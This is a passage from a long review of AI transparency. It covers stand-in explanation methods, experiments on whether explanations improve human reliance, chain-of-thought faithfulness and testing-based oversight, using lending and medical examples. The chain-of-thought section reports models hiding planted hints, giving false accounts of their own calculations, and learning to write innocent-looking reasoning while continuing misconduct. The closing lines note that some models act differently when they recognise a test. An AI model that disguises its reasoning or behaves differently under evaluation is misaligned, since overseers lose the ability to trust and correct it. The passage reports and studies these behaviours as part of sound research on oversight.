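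Bonezzi and colleagues warn that demanding more transparency from algorithms than from less accurate people may harm society. The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine, points out that the warning depends on good evidence that the algorithms are more accurate.

### Faulty designs and reasons nobody can state

Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, defend a higher standard of transparency for algorithms than for people in two kinds of situation. One is when the design is faulty. On Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max, the software that adjusted the plane's angle relied heavily on a single sensor. When the sensor malfunctioned, the software pushed the nose down, and 189 people died. Anyone who wants to prevent another such crash needs to know about the sensor. An explanation in terms of beliefs and desires, in which the software "believed"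 that the plane was climbing and "decided" to correct this, leaves the sensor out.

Zerilli and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, nobody had argued that algorithms could be more transparent than people. Günther and Kasirzadeh argue that algorithms can be more transparent in their design, because engineers can often inspect and change them in ways that neuroscientists can't with a brain. They add that people are more responsible for what they design, and so should by default make it as transparent as they reasonably can. They also mention, without developing the point, that people have a right to privacy that machines lack.

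The crash shows that explanations in terms of beliefs and desires aren't always enough. But an engineer could state the fault in one sentence, and the people who needed to know it were investigators, not passengers. The example supports giving overseers access to a system's design. It doesn't settle whether anyone has to understand a neural network's internal calculations.

Their other situation concerns those calculations. They imagine a network that detects dogs in pictures from 1,200 numbers, x₁ to x₁₂₀₀, which represent pixel colours. It combines them into new quantities, and one that strongly affects the verdict might be x₁⁷ · x₄ · ∛x₅ / x₂³. This quantity may work very well, but it doesn't correspond to any belief a person could state, such as that dogs have four legs. The network therefore has no reasons of the kind that Zerilli and colleagues want companies to give. A simpler program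 could supply an approximate reason, but nobody could check whether it was faithful to the network's calculation.

This is a good objection to the first premise, since people can at least state reasons that other people understand, but it is a weaker argument for a higher standard of transparency. Günther and Kasirzadeh say that for such systems we must fall back on explanations of the design. Here that means the formula itself, from which a refused loan applicant would learn nothing and a banking supervisor very little. If no useful explanation exists, demanding one amounts to banning the system from serious decisions. Whether a ban would be wise depends on how well the alternatives perform, and Günther and Kasirzadeh accept that the harm of losing a powerful system could override their default.

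### Living up to one's reasons

Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, points out that when participants in the choice-blindness experiments later saw the same two faces, they kept choosing the one they had defended, not the one they had originally picked. In a related study, Strandberg and colleagues tricked people into believing that they had taken the opposite side on a political question. Many adopted the new opinion and still held it a week later, especially if they had given reasons for it.

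Peters concludes that giving a reason is partly a commitment. Suppose a recruiter tells a rejected candidate that he lacks experience, when she actually disliked his manner. If she hires someone with less experience the next week, her colleagues will call her inconsistent. To avoid this, she starts rejecting candidates who lack experience, so the false reason she gave the first time becomes her real reason in later decisions.

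A program that explains a neural network's outputs has no such effect on the network. Suppose the network predicts that a prisoner will reoffend, and the program attributes the prediction to his age when the network actually relied on his ethnicity, which is correlated with age in the data. The network will go on using ethnicity until programmers notice and correct it. Peters also worries that if AI explanations sound like human ones, people will assume a commitment that isn't there.

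Peters also argues, in favour of human experts, that their intuitions often began as conscious lessons. A doctor who can no longer say why she is sure of a diagnosis may be applying rules that she once learned explicitly and that her profession had examined. He admits that prejudices can become habits in the same way. He claims only that people are sometimes more transparent than AI, and he knew of no study that had compared how well human and AI explanations predict later decisions.

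The recruiter's new consistency doesn't help the candidate she has already rejected, who still received a false reason. It also depends on somebody noticing when she breaks her own rule. Peters expects the effect to be strongest where other people check decisions closely, as in medicine and the courts. Much of the human advantage he describes therefore comes from institutions.

Institutions could therefore do something similar for AI. An auditor could compare the reasons a bank gives with its model's later decisions, and require the bank to retrain the model if they diverge. Peters sets aside such combinations of people and machines. The recruiter closes the gap between her stated reasons and her decisions by changing her decisions. The results of Plunkett and colleagues suggest that training can also close it by changing a model's reports to fit its decisions. In both cases, somebody has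 to check that the stated reasons match the decisions.

### Familiar and unfamiliar minds

Hill accepts the first premise for the sake of argument and disputes the second. Even if people can see equally little of a human mind and an AI system, he argues, the hidden processes may differ. Human minds evolved slowly, in similar environments, and work much the same way in everyone, whereas AI systems learn from very different data, pursue different goals and change quickly. Hill thinks people can tolerate opacity in other people because the hidden processes are stable, uniform and fairly safe.

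Hill's most extreme example is a machine that turns the universe into paper clips because it finds a strange way of fulfilling its instructions. No human official would do this, however poorly she understood her own motives. His other example is racism, which takes fairly predictable forms in humans. He worries that AI will develop new forms that are better hidden, and a plausible explanation after the fact would make matters worse by disguising the real process. Hill denies that his distrust is prejudice against machines. He would distrust a new kind of human just as much if their minds were as varied and quick to change as AI systems.

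Hill supports all this with examples rather than measurements, and he may exaggerate how alike people are. A model that nobody updates is also steadier than a person in one way, because it doesn't get tired or bored. His point is more convincing about AI systems as a group, because the way one model fails may be a poor guide to how its successor will, whereas surgeons tend to fail in fairly similar ways.

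Hill doesn't discuss oversight, but his point matters for it because the institutions that oversee professionals developed around human psychology. An examination board asks a trainee doctor a limited number of questions and infers that she knows the rest. This works because someone who can identify a rare tumour can nearly always identify a common one. Simion and Kelp's imagined cancer-diagnosis system, which misses the simplest tumours, could do well on the hard questions and still be dangerous. A medical licence can last for years because a surgeon's skills usually change slowly, whereas a company may replace its model within months. Patients ask for a second opinion because two doctors are unlikely to make the same mistake, but a second copy of a model will probably repeat the first copy's mistake.

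Zerilli and colleagues anticipate some of these differences. They compare compulsory software updates to the courses that doctors must take to keep up to date. The comparison is imperfect, because an update can introduce new faults, while a course rarely makes a doctor less competent. They also argue that a machine needs no threat of fines or disgrace, because it isn't tempted to misbehave. Even if they are right, an institution that relies on such threats would have to catch the machine's mistakes in some other way.

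So even if the first premise is true, it might not help the argument from institutions much. A loan officer and a lending model might be equally opaque, yet the rules that keep the officer honest might miss most of what goes wrong with the model.

### The best reply for defenders of oversight

Defenders of institutional oversight can accept all of this, because they don't have to claim that AI needs only the same oversight as people. Zerilli and colleagues want oversight to depend on what is at stake. For film recommendations, it may be enough to certify a system before anyone uses it. For parole decisions, they want regular independent reviews of how well the decision-maker, human or machine, performs. They even allow that stricter regulation would probably be justified for AI that was much more accurate and less discriminatory than people, since there would otherwise be little reason to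 adopt it.

Defenders can add that some tests are much easier to run on a machine. A supervisor can't show a loan officer the same application a thousand times, changing only the applicant's age, because he would notice. She can run this test on a copy of a model in minutes, without harming anyone. If people are as bad at reporting hidden influences as Zerilli and colleagues believe, the test may reveal more about the model than an interview would about the officer.

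Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026) offer defenders another argument in *All you need is…. justification*. They hold that what people want from transparency, including fairness, trustworthiness and the ability to challenge a decision, is better served by showing why the decision is correct than by showing how the algorithm reached it. A judge's ruling can be sound even if she had private motives for it, and an appeal court can assess her published reasons without knowing those motives. Similarly, a bank could show that an applicant's debts were too high for the loan, whatever went on inside its model.

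This works best where somebody can judge the decision on its merits. It helps less with a forecast that a prisoner will reoffend, because nobody can know at the time whether the forecast is right. And a model could make decisions that each look justifiable but treat one group worse overall, so a supervisor would also need to examine its decisions together.

A related weakness of testing is that inspectors mostly find the faults they think to look for. With people, inspectors know from long experience where to look. Hill worries that AI will fail in ways nobody has thought of. The overseer would then have to either see enough of the system to spot the danger in advance or notice the harm soon after it begins, which is hard in a field like lending.

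## How good a reason for trust is an explanation?

A bank that cannot understand how its neural network makes decisions can still use software to generate a reason for every refusal. Accurate reasons could help applicants dispute decisions and might help inspectors notice faults they hadn't thought to test for, but the usual way of generating reasons does not guarantee that they are accurate.

### How a stand-in explains a refusal

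Suppose the network refuses a loan to a woman who earns £28,000 a year. Methods of the most popular kind, of which LIME is a well-known example, explain the refusal without looking inside the network:

1. The software gathers many applications that resemble hers. These can be copies of her own with some details changed, or applications from real people.
2. It runs them all through the network and records the scores.
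3. It fits a simple model to those scores, such as a weighted sum of income, debts and years in the job. It looks for the weights that minimise the total, over all the applications, of *closeness to hers × (network's score − weighted sum)²*. The simple model therefore has to match the network best on the applications most like hers.
4. It reports the items with the largest weights as the reasons for the refusal.

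In *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021) stress that the simple model learns from the network's outputs, not from original data such as records of which past borrowers repaid. It is trained only to imitate the network, and it can do that well for the wrong reasons.

Suppose the network in fact refuses everyone who lives in the north of the city, as this woman does, and accepts everyone in the south. The bank has told its explanation software to consider only financial details, because customers expect those to matter. The software compares 100 similar applicants. The north is poorer, so they divide like this:

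| | Earns under £30,000 | Earns £30,000 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Lives in the north | 45 (network refuses) | 5 (network refuses) |
| Lives in the south | 5 (network accepts) | 45 (network accepts) |

The rule "refuse anyone who earns under £30,000" gives the same decision as the network for the 45 poorer northerners and the 45 richer southerners, who make up 90 of the 100 people. So the bank tells the woman that her income was too low. She finds a better job and reapplies on £32,000, and the network refuses her again, because her income never made any difference.

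A 90% agreement rate shows only that two rules usually give the same verdict on the same people, though it would look respectable in a report to a regulator. To find out which details affect the network's verdicts, the bank would have to change them one at a time. Raising everyone's income alone would change no verdicts, but changing the woman's address to one in the south would get her the loan.

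Adding the address to the software's list would fix this example, but it wouldn't help with a network that relies on patterns nobody has a name for, like the formula of multiplied pixel values that Günther and Kasirzadeh imagined. *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations* (Mattioli, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) also points out that a decision usually has many possible explanations rather than a single right one, since many different changes to an application might have reversed it. A complete explanation would be too long for anyone to understand, so whoever writes a readable one has to decide what to leave out.

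### The case against requiring explanations in medicine

Babic and colleagues argue that regulators should not require explanations before medical AI can be sold. They think a doctor who reads a plausible reason for a diagnosis gains only "ersatz understanding". She feels she understands the device better, but she has learned only about a second model built to approximate it.

The explanations may also be unstable. Changing a few pixels of a scan can produce a very different explanation, and even experts may be unable to say why. If a device harms a patient, the stand-in's explanation may mislead investigators. Many devices also combine several opaque components, so investigators would have to piece together partial explanations of each.

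A legal requirement for explanations would also limit developers to selling models that a simpler model can imitate. Babic and colleagues expect this to do little harm where the data consist of a few meaningful facts about each patient, but to reduce accuracy in tasks like reading images or genetic sequences. One of their examples is RhythmAnalytics, a neural network that detects more than 15 kinds of irregular heartbeat. They think its accuracy matters more to patients than understanding how it works.

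Babic and colleagues would rather have regulators check how a device performs when used by the doctors it is meant for, with clinical trials for at least some of the riskier devices. In 2021 the US Food and Drug Administration cleared most AI devices as substantially equivalent to something already on the market, usually without requiring a trial. They compare AI to prescription drugs, since many doctors know little about the trials behind a drug but prescribe it because they trust the agency that approved it. This is a strong form of the argument from institutions, because it doesn't require anyone to know how the device reaches its diagnoses.

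They make an exception for rationing. If a hospital uses AI to decide which patients get one of its few dialysis machines, they want a model simple enough to read, even if it is less accurate, so that everyone can know the procedure in advance.

Much of their case depends on the prediction that explanations will make doctors overconfident instead of more discerning. Researchers have since tested versions of this prediction many times, though mostly on laypeople.

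### Do explanations help people catch mistakes?

An explanation is a useful basis for trust if it helps people accept an AI's advice when the advice is right and reject it when it is wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) sets out the standard terms, which are over-reliance for accepting wrong advice and under-reliance for rejecting right advice. An explanation that only makes people more likely to accept advice, whether right or wrong, reduces under-reliance but increases over-reliance.

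In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues helped establish how to study whether an explanation is a good reason for trust. They varied how many facts a model used and whether people could see its workings, then separately measured whether people could predict its output, how far they departed from its advice and whether they noticed its errors. The separation matters because someone could learn to predict a model perfectly and still not notice when it is wrong.

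In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) had people solve three sets of problems with advice from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. The advice improved their accuracy, but adding explanations did not improve it further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the advice whether or not it was correct. Earlier studies had found that explanations helped, but only where the AI alone did better than both the people and the human-AI teams. In that situation, anything that makes people agree with the AI more often will raise their scores, even a worthless explanation.

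*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) found much the same with reasons written in fluent prose. The researchers asked 240 people in Germany and Austria who had bought or evaluated used cars whether the prices of 16 cars were reasonable. Everyone saw a verdict from GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model, and half also saw its reasons. The researchers chose the cars so that the AI was right about 75% of them, as judged by three independent experts.

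People who saw reasons followed correct advice 74.6% of the time, compared with 69.9% for people who did not. They overruled wrong advice 37.7% of the time, compared with 40.0%, a difference small enough to be chance. Because the AI was usually right, their accuracy rose by about three percentage points, but they were no better at telling good advice from bad. Accepting every verdict would have given an accuracy of about 75%, higher than the 66.9% achieved by the best of the experiment's four groups.

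Some participants also saw two further verdicts, one that the AI had based only on the photographs and one based only on the technical details. People treated agreement between the two as confirmation, but did not grow suspicious when they conflicted. The researchers had made the AI equally accurate in both cases, so agreement was no evidence that its advice was right. Showing the separate verdicts, a modest form of transparency, reduced the rate at which people overruled wrong advice from 41.9% to 35.8%.

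The content of an explanation does seem to matter. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people difficult factual questions along with answers from an imaginary chatbot called Theta. Explanations that supported an answer made people rely on it more, whether it was right or wrong. Clickable sources increased reliance on right answers by less than explanations did, but reduced reliance on wrong ones. People also relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself.

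Findings in the wider literature are mixed. Mishra and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which AI advice improved people's performance but adding explanations did not improve it further. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) lists several experiments in which explanations did improve accuracy or reliance, but describes the results for different styles of explanation as contrasting.

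The most encouraging result concerns experts. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) describes an experiment by Senoner and colleagues in which radiologists used AI to look for lung lesions in chest X-rays. Some also saw a heatmap highlighting the parts of the image that most influenced the AI. These radiologists were 4.7 percentage points more accurate. They were more likely to follow the AI when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong, unlike the car buyers who were given explanations.

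A plausible reason for the difference is that a radiologist can look at the highlighted patch and judge for herself whether it contains a lesion. The heatmap directs her to evidence that she knows how to assess, and so does a link to a source for someone checking a fact. A confident paragraph about the price of a car gives most people little they can check. If this is right, explanations help most where the reader could nearly have done without the AI, and they protect laypeople least. (Whether explanations make people *say* they trust an AI more is a different matter, since even an empty explanation can do that.)

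### Does a model's written reasoning show what drove its answer?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, offer a kind of explanation that a stand-in cannot. Many write out their reasoning step by step before they answer, which researchers call chain of thought. Each word the model writes becomes part of the input for the next, so the reasoning may help to produce the answer. It may also have no effect on the answer, which the model would have given anyway.

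In 2025 researchers at Anthropic added a hint to questions, such as "the answer is C", and checked whether the model's written reasoning mentioned it. The models usually gave the suggested answer, often when they would have chosen another without the hint. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, about 39%. In lending, a hint might be a note in the file from a branch manager who dislikes the applicant. The model would recommend refusal and cite her debts without mentioning the note.

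Other researchers have examined the internal activity of a model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. When they gave it a trigonometry problem and a hint that the answer was 4, it wrote out a derivation that ended in 4. They found that it had worked backwards from the hint and made up an intermediate value to fit. The model also added 36 and 59 partly by a kind of lookup, in which it recognised a number near 36 plus a number near 60. When asked how it had done the sum, it described adding the digits and carrying, the method taught in school.

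Barez and colleagues hold that written reasoning is faithful only if changing a step would change the answer, the answer depends on the steps and not on something unmentioned, and the steps leave out no important cause. With some hesitation, they add that the reasoning should be sound. Researchers often skip these checks. Of 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought, mostly from 2024 and 2025, Barez and colleagues classed 217 as depending on the assumption that the written reasoning reflects how the model works. Among medical papers, they classed 14 out of 35 this way.

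But planted hints are an artificial test. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, point out that newer models fall for them less often, so the test tells researchers less and less. They propose measuring how far an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do next. First, a model answers a question, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer. Then an observer, which is another AI model, predicts its answer about a slightly different patient, once without seeing the explanation and once after seeing it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

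(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If the observer is right 70% of the time without the explanation and 80% with it, the score is 10 ÷ 30, or about 33%. Across 18 models from 2025 and 7,000 pairs of questions, the scores ranged from 11% to 37%. The explanations therefore contained information about how the models decide, but most of the observers' errors remained.

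Some explanations were worse than none. Depending on the model, about 5% to 15% led all five observers to the wrong prediction. In one case, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had to choose between staying on course and killing four men, or swerving and killing four women. It stayed on course and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved into the men. Anyone who had taken the explanation seriously would have expected the model to stay on course again.

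Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, avoid planted hints in another way. They have an AI agent search ordinary conversations for odd behaviour, then try different edits to the prompt to find the cause. For example, Google's Gemma 3 misdescribed the output of a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts. The code's two inputs were misleadingly named "max" and "min". When the agent renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30 attempts. On models that write out their reasoning, the method found many behaviours whose causes were hard to predict from that reasoning.

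An investigation of this kind costs a dollar or two, so an overseer with access to the model doesn't have to rely on the model's own explanation of its behavior. Karvonen and colleagues gave an AI three tools that read a model's internal activity, but none improved the AI's predictions of the effects of such edits.

Two studies reached different results on whether models have special knowledge of themselves. Mayne and colleagues found that a model's own explanations were only slightly more informative than those another model wrote for the same answer, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points on their score. Karvonen and colleagues trained two small models to predict their own behaviour and each other's, and found that neither had an advantage in predicting itself. The studies used different tasks, so both results may be right.

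Written reasoning appears to be more reliable on hard problems, where the model needs the intermediate steps to reach the answer. On other problems it can be "performative", a term *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) takes from earlier work, meaning that the model keeps writing long after it has settled on an answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) tests for this by inserting mistakes into the reasoning and checking whether they affect what the model writes next. Performative reasoning is a problem for oversight because many decisions that affect the public, such as those on routine loan applications, may be easy enough for a model to make without written reasoning.

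Oversight could also make the problem worse. Barez and colleagues cite an experiment in which developers penalised a model during training whenever its reasoning revealed misconduct. The model learned to write innocent-looking reasoning and continued the misconduct. A regulator that approved models because their reasoning read well would give companies a motive to train them in much the same way. Mayne and colleagues tested only situations in which a model had no obvious reason to mislead anyone, and they say it is unknown whether their results hold elsewhere. Clean reasoning is weak evidence of good behaviour, although monitoring written reasoning can still catch misconduct because the reasoning may reveal some of it.

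### Honest explanations can fail too

Truong, Puranam and Tsetlin (2025) argue in *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable* that an explanation can fail even when the explainer knows the true one and wants to share it. They represent each person's knowledge as a network of linked concepts. The explainer has to find a concept that the listener already has and build a chain from it to the new one. For example, an engineer who wants to explain to a doctor a model that combines many decision trees might start with the mathematics, which she can't follow. She would understand if he compared the model to asking several colleagues for a second opinion, but he may not think of that during a short consultation.

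In the simplest version of their model, the explainer knows *N* concepts, the listener also knows *K* of them, and the explainer tries them one at a time without knowing which are shared. The explainer needs *N* ÷ (*K* + 1) attempts on average to find a shared concept. For an explainer who knows 300 concepts, that is 10 attempts if 29 are shared and 100 if only 2 are.

Attempts take time, and each failure suggests that the explainer and the listener have less in common than they hoped. Suppose the listener starts out thinking that any amount of overlap, from none to total, is equally likely. The first attempt then has a one-in-two chance of working, and if it fails, the second has a chance of about one in three. If the time each attempt takes is worth 40% as much to her as the explanation, she should let the explainer try once and stop if that fails, even though they may have plenty in common.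 She can then reject the advice or take it on trust.

The argument shows only that explanation can fail, a weaker claim than the paper's title suggests. Some of Truong and colleagues' assumptions are generous, such as that the listener will accept a chain of any length, so real explanations may fail more often than those in their model. But few explainers search blindly. A good teacher has a fair idea of what her students know, and a chatbot trained on thousands of introductory textbooks might too. Truong and colleagues also assume that the explainer has an explanation to give. For a large neural network, finding one is usually harder than getting it across.

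Who should receive an explanation depends partly on who can understand it. A bank's engineers may be able to explain a system to a banking supervisor that they could never explain to the public, because she shares far more concepts with them than an applicant does and can spend weeks on the question if the bank is large enough.

### What an approximate explanation is good for

Hatherley and colleagues concede that a stand-in doesn't reproduce a model's reasoning, but they think critics ask too much of it. Scientists learn a great deal from idealised models that are strictly false. In an experiment they cite by Wang and Yin, post hoc explanations made people better at predicting how a model's output would change when its input changed. A doctor who can do this can better judge how much weight to give the output.

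How well this defence works depends on what someone wants to do with an approximate explanation. In the lending example, a person who believed the income rule would correctly predict the network's decision on 90 of the 100 applicants, which might be all a loan officer needs. But the same rule was useless to the woman who wanted to know what to change.

Hatherley and colleagues also argue that explanations can help doctors justify their decisions to patients and colleagues. They would combine these explanations with what Theunissen and Browning call "institutional explanations", which cover matters like how the company designed the system, what it did to avoid bias and why anyone should trust it. This seems sensible, but the explanation then depends partly on the sort of evidence that oversight supplies, so on this view explanations can supplement oversight but can't replace it.

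They acknowledge a difficulty with justifications that aren't the real reasons for a decision. Their example is a manager who says she is rejecting a proposal for lack of money when she is really worried about her own position. Lack of money may be a good reason to reject it, but finding the money wouldn't change her mind. The loan applicant ran into the same difficulty when she raised her income.

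To reduce over-reliance, Hatherley and colleagues suggest making doctors commit to their own diagnosis before they see the AI's, or wait 30 seconds for it. Mishra and colleagues note that such measures work but require more effort. A busy hospital might therefore be tempted to switch them off.

### Models that need no stand-in

In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin proposed, more radically, that people stop explaining opaque models in high-stakes decisions and instead use models they can read. She argued that an imperfect explanation must be wrong somewhere, while a perfectly faithful one would be identical to the model it explained, so nobody would need the original.

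A readable model might be a short decision tree, or a scorecard that adds points for income and subtracts them for debts and missed payments. The explanation of a refusal is then the calculation that produced it, so it can't be unfaithful. If the bank in the example had used a scorecard, any inspector could have seen the line that deducted points for living in the north. Reading a scorecard doesn't show that its rules are good, and a very long one could still be too hard to follow, but people can at least debate the rules that were actually used.

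Mattioli and colleagues accept that accurate, readable models may be feasible. They describe the trade-off between accuracy and readability, which is the usual objection to readable models, as often claimed but disputed. Babic and colleagues are otherwise sceptical of explanations, but they exempt readable models from most of their criticism. They agree that complex models may offer little advantage where the data consist of a modest number of meaningful facts. Many loan applications contain data of this kind, so a bank that wants to use an opaque network should perhaps have to show that a scorecard would do noticeably worse.

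Rudin's proposal is much harder to apply to X-rays, where the raw data are millions of pixels, or to language models. Researchers have begun building language models in which most of the weights are zero, which makes it easier to trace how the remaining ones produce an output. Barez and colleagues consider this promising but report that such models perform worse than ordinary ones of the same size. To perform as well, they would have to be so much larger that building them is currently impractical.

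## Can tested performance take the place of explanation?

Some models are too complex for people to understand, and software-generated explanations of them can mislead. An overseer can still test how well such a model works. People already accept test results as evidence for medicines, and in 2019 the philosopher Alex John London argued that they should do the same for medical AI.

### Treatments that worked before anyone knew why

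London points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, and its mechanism is still uncertain. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard disagree with London's conclusion in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI* (2022), but note that other writers have added penicillin and paracetamol to the list. Patients who refused these drugs until someone could explain them would have suffered needlessly.

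Plausible explanations have supported harmful treatments. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less drastic operations for breast cancer, on the theory that removing as much tissue as possible made the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed that the theory was false. Researchers also hoped that large doses of vitamins would prevent cancer. They tested beta-carotene in people at high risk of lung cancer, but stopped one trial early because participants taking it got lung cancer and died more often than participants who weren't taking it. About half of all drugs that reach the last stage of trials fail, although each has a theory behind it.

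London concludes that where people understand causes poorly, as in much of medicine, careful testing is better evidence than an explanation. He thinks structural engineering is different, because engineers know enough about loads and materials to work out whether a bridge will stand. Choosing a less accurate model means missing some diagnoses, so he calls a blanket preference for simpler models "simply a lethal prejudice". Members of the public seem to share his priorities in healthcare. But he would let hospitals use a model only for the tasks on which it has been validated, much as regulators approve a drug for particular conditions.

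The history of mastectomy shows the danger of relying on theories of disease, but reading a model is slightly different. A doctor who reads a model learns what it will do to her patients, though not whether it is right about the body.

### The pneumonia patients with asthma

In 2015 the computer scientist Rich Caruana and his colleagues published a model that predicts which pneumonia patients are likely to die, which could help a hospital decide whom to admit. According to *Interpretable machine learning* (2019), they used a dataset of 14,199 patients. The model adds up a separate contribution to the risk from each fact about a patient, plus some contributions from pairs of facts, so a doctor can examine each contribution on its own. Alarmingly, a history of asthma lowered the predicted risk of death.

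Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the patients with asthma in the data died less often than other patients. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) reports that Caruana's team checked the data and concluded that the reason was probably the prompt, aggressive care these patients typically got. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to admit would have given them low priority for the care that had kept them alive.

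Critics of opaque AI argue that somebody must be able to read the model. A neural network that predicted patients' risk of death was more accurate than a readable model, but it also ranked asthma patients as low risk and had no separate entry for asthma that a doctor could notice. Testing it on more records would not have exposed the problem. Suppose 5% of asthma patients die with intensive care and 20% would die without it. A model that predicts 5% will match new hospital records until the hospital acts on the prediction and withholds the care.

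London, by contrast, argues that the network correctly predicted who would die *given the care that hospitals normally provide*, and that it could have helped to find patients for whom normal care isn't enough. The mistake would have been to use it to decide who needs care, a task for which nobody had validated it. He adds that every patient's recorded outcome depends on their treatment, so a doctor who corrects the entry for asthma may miss many similar distortions. Both he and *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* say that giving the model information about treatment would probably fix the problem.

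London seems right about what the error was. But his rule helps only if someone notices that the two tasks differ, and Caruana's team noticed because they could read their model. A clinical trial might also have revealed the difference, though perhaps some patients would have died. A sceptical inspector might have found it by asking how the hospitals had treated the patients in the records. She would have needed to think of that question and to understand the data, which is easier than understanding a neural network.

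### What makes a system reliable?

*Grounds for trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2019) offers a philosophical theory, called computational reliabilism, of when people may believe the results of a computation that nobody can follow. It adapts Alvin Goldman's view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman compares such a process to a reliable espresso machine. An unreliable machine may make a good cup by luck, but if a reliable one makes a good cup today, the next will probably be good too.

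Durán and Formanek were writing about computer simulations, and they list four sources of evidence that a simulation is reliable:

- *Verification and validation.* Verification checks that the program correctly solves the equations it is supposed to solve, and validation compares its results with measurements of the real world.
- *Robustness analysis.* Researchers check whether models built in different ways agree. In one study, two very different simulations of an epidemic in Italy closely agreed on its timing, though one had 5% to 10% more of the population affected.
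- *A history of successes and failures* with the techniques used.
- *Expert knowledge* about which assumptions and results are plausible. Durán and Formanek consider this rather weak evidence on its own.

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, extend the theory to medicine. They imagine a system called dose-AI that calculates doses of chemotherapy, and argue that doctors may trust its doses because it is reliable. They doubt that explanation software could justify the same trust, since somebody would have to vouch for that software too. But reliability has a similar problem, because Durán and Formanek require the tests themselves to be reliable and admit that they can't say where this chain of checks ends. Durán and Jongsma still end up calling transparency necessary, though not sufficient, for establishing that an algorithm is reliable.

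They add that a reliable prediction doesn't settle what to do. If a system warns that a premature baby is at risk of sepsis, two doctors who are both trying to keep the baby safe may respond differently. One may give antibiotics at once, while the other waits for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects.

Reliability in this theory means more than a high score on a test. Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, discusses a neural network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang built in 2016 to tell criminals from non-criminals by their faces. They used more than 1,850 identity photographs, and the network scored 0.954 on a standard measure where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. When they shuffled the labels and retrained it, its accuracy fell to 48%, which suggests that it had originally found some real pattern in the photographs. Durán still argues that the output of such a network does not justify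 believing that someone is a criminal, because facial features alone are no basis for that belief.

This is surely the right verdict, but it depends on knowing what evidence the network used. That was easy here because the network saw only faces. If a lending model draws on thousands of facts about each applicant, an expert can't tell whether the model relies on sensible ones without looking inside it or running experiments on it. Under the theory, we don't need to follow every step of a calculation, but we still need to know something about how the system works.

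### What a clean test record proves

Suppose a system makes no mistakes in *n* independent tests. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

| Tests without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day at that rate, with a million uses |
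|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

So a system that passed all 3,000 of its tests could still fail 1,000 times a day. Its true failure rate may be far lower, but 3,000 tests are too few to show that.

How much testing is enough depends on how much harm each failure does and on what the system would replace. If doctors make a certain mistake 1% of the time, about 300 tests without that mistake are enough to suggest that a machine makes it less often. If a disaster would be unacceptable even once in a million uses, ruling it out takes about three million tests without a failure. Schmidt and Blatt (2026) argue in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* that the more harm an error could do, the more reliable a system should be before anyone relies on it. Showing that a system fails a tenth as often takes about ten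 times as many tests, so testing alone is least practical where errors could do the most harm.

The bound is also weaker for small groups. If 2% of the patients in 3,000 failure-free tests have asthma, only 60 tests involve them, and the upper bound on the failure rate for these patients is about 5%.

Even these figures hold only if the tests are independent and the company reports all of them. Thousands of scans from one hospital may share quirks, and would then provide less evidence than the same number of independent scans. Selective reporting can also mislead. Suppose a company builds 20 versions of a system, each with a true failure rate of 0.1%. Any one version has about a 5% chance of passing 3,000 tests without a failure, but the chance that at least one of the 20 will is about 64%. If the company publishes only that version's results, the public will think the system is safer than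 the evidence warrants, so an inspector would need to know about the other 19 versions.

Two further assumptions are harder to check. The first is that the tests resemble real use. Grote, Genin and Sullivan observe in *Reliability in Machine Learning* that models often achieve impressive accuracy in training conditions and then fail unexpectedly in real use. This assumption would have failed for the pneumonia models as soon as a hospital used them, because their predictions would have changed how doctors treated patients.

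The second assumption is that the system behaves the same way in tests and in use. A lithium tablet bought next year will contain the same drug, but a company can replace its AI model overnight, and the old test results may not apply to the new version. Some recent models also behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested.

### Accurate tools and worse decisions

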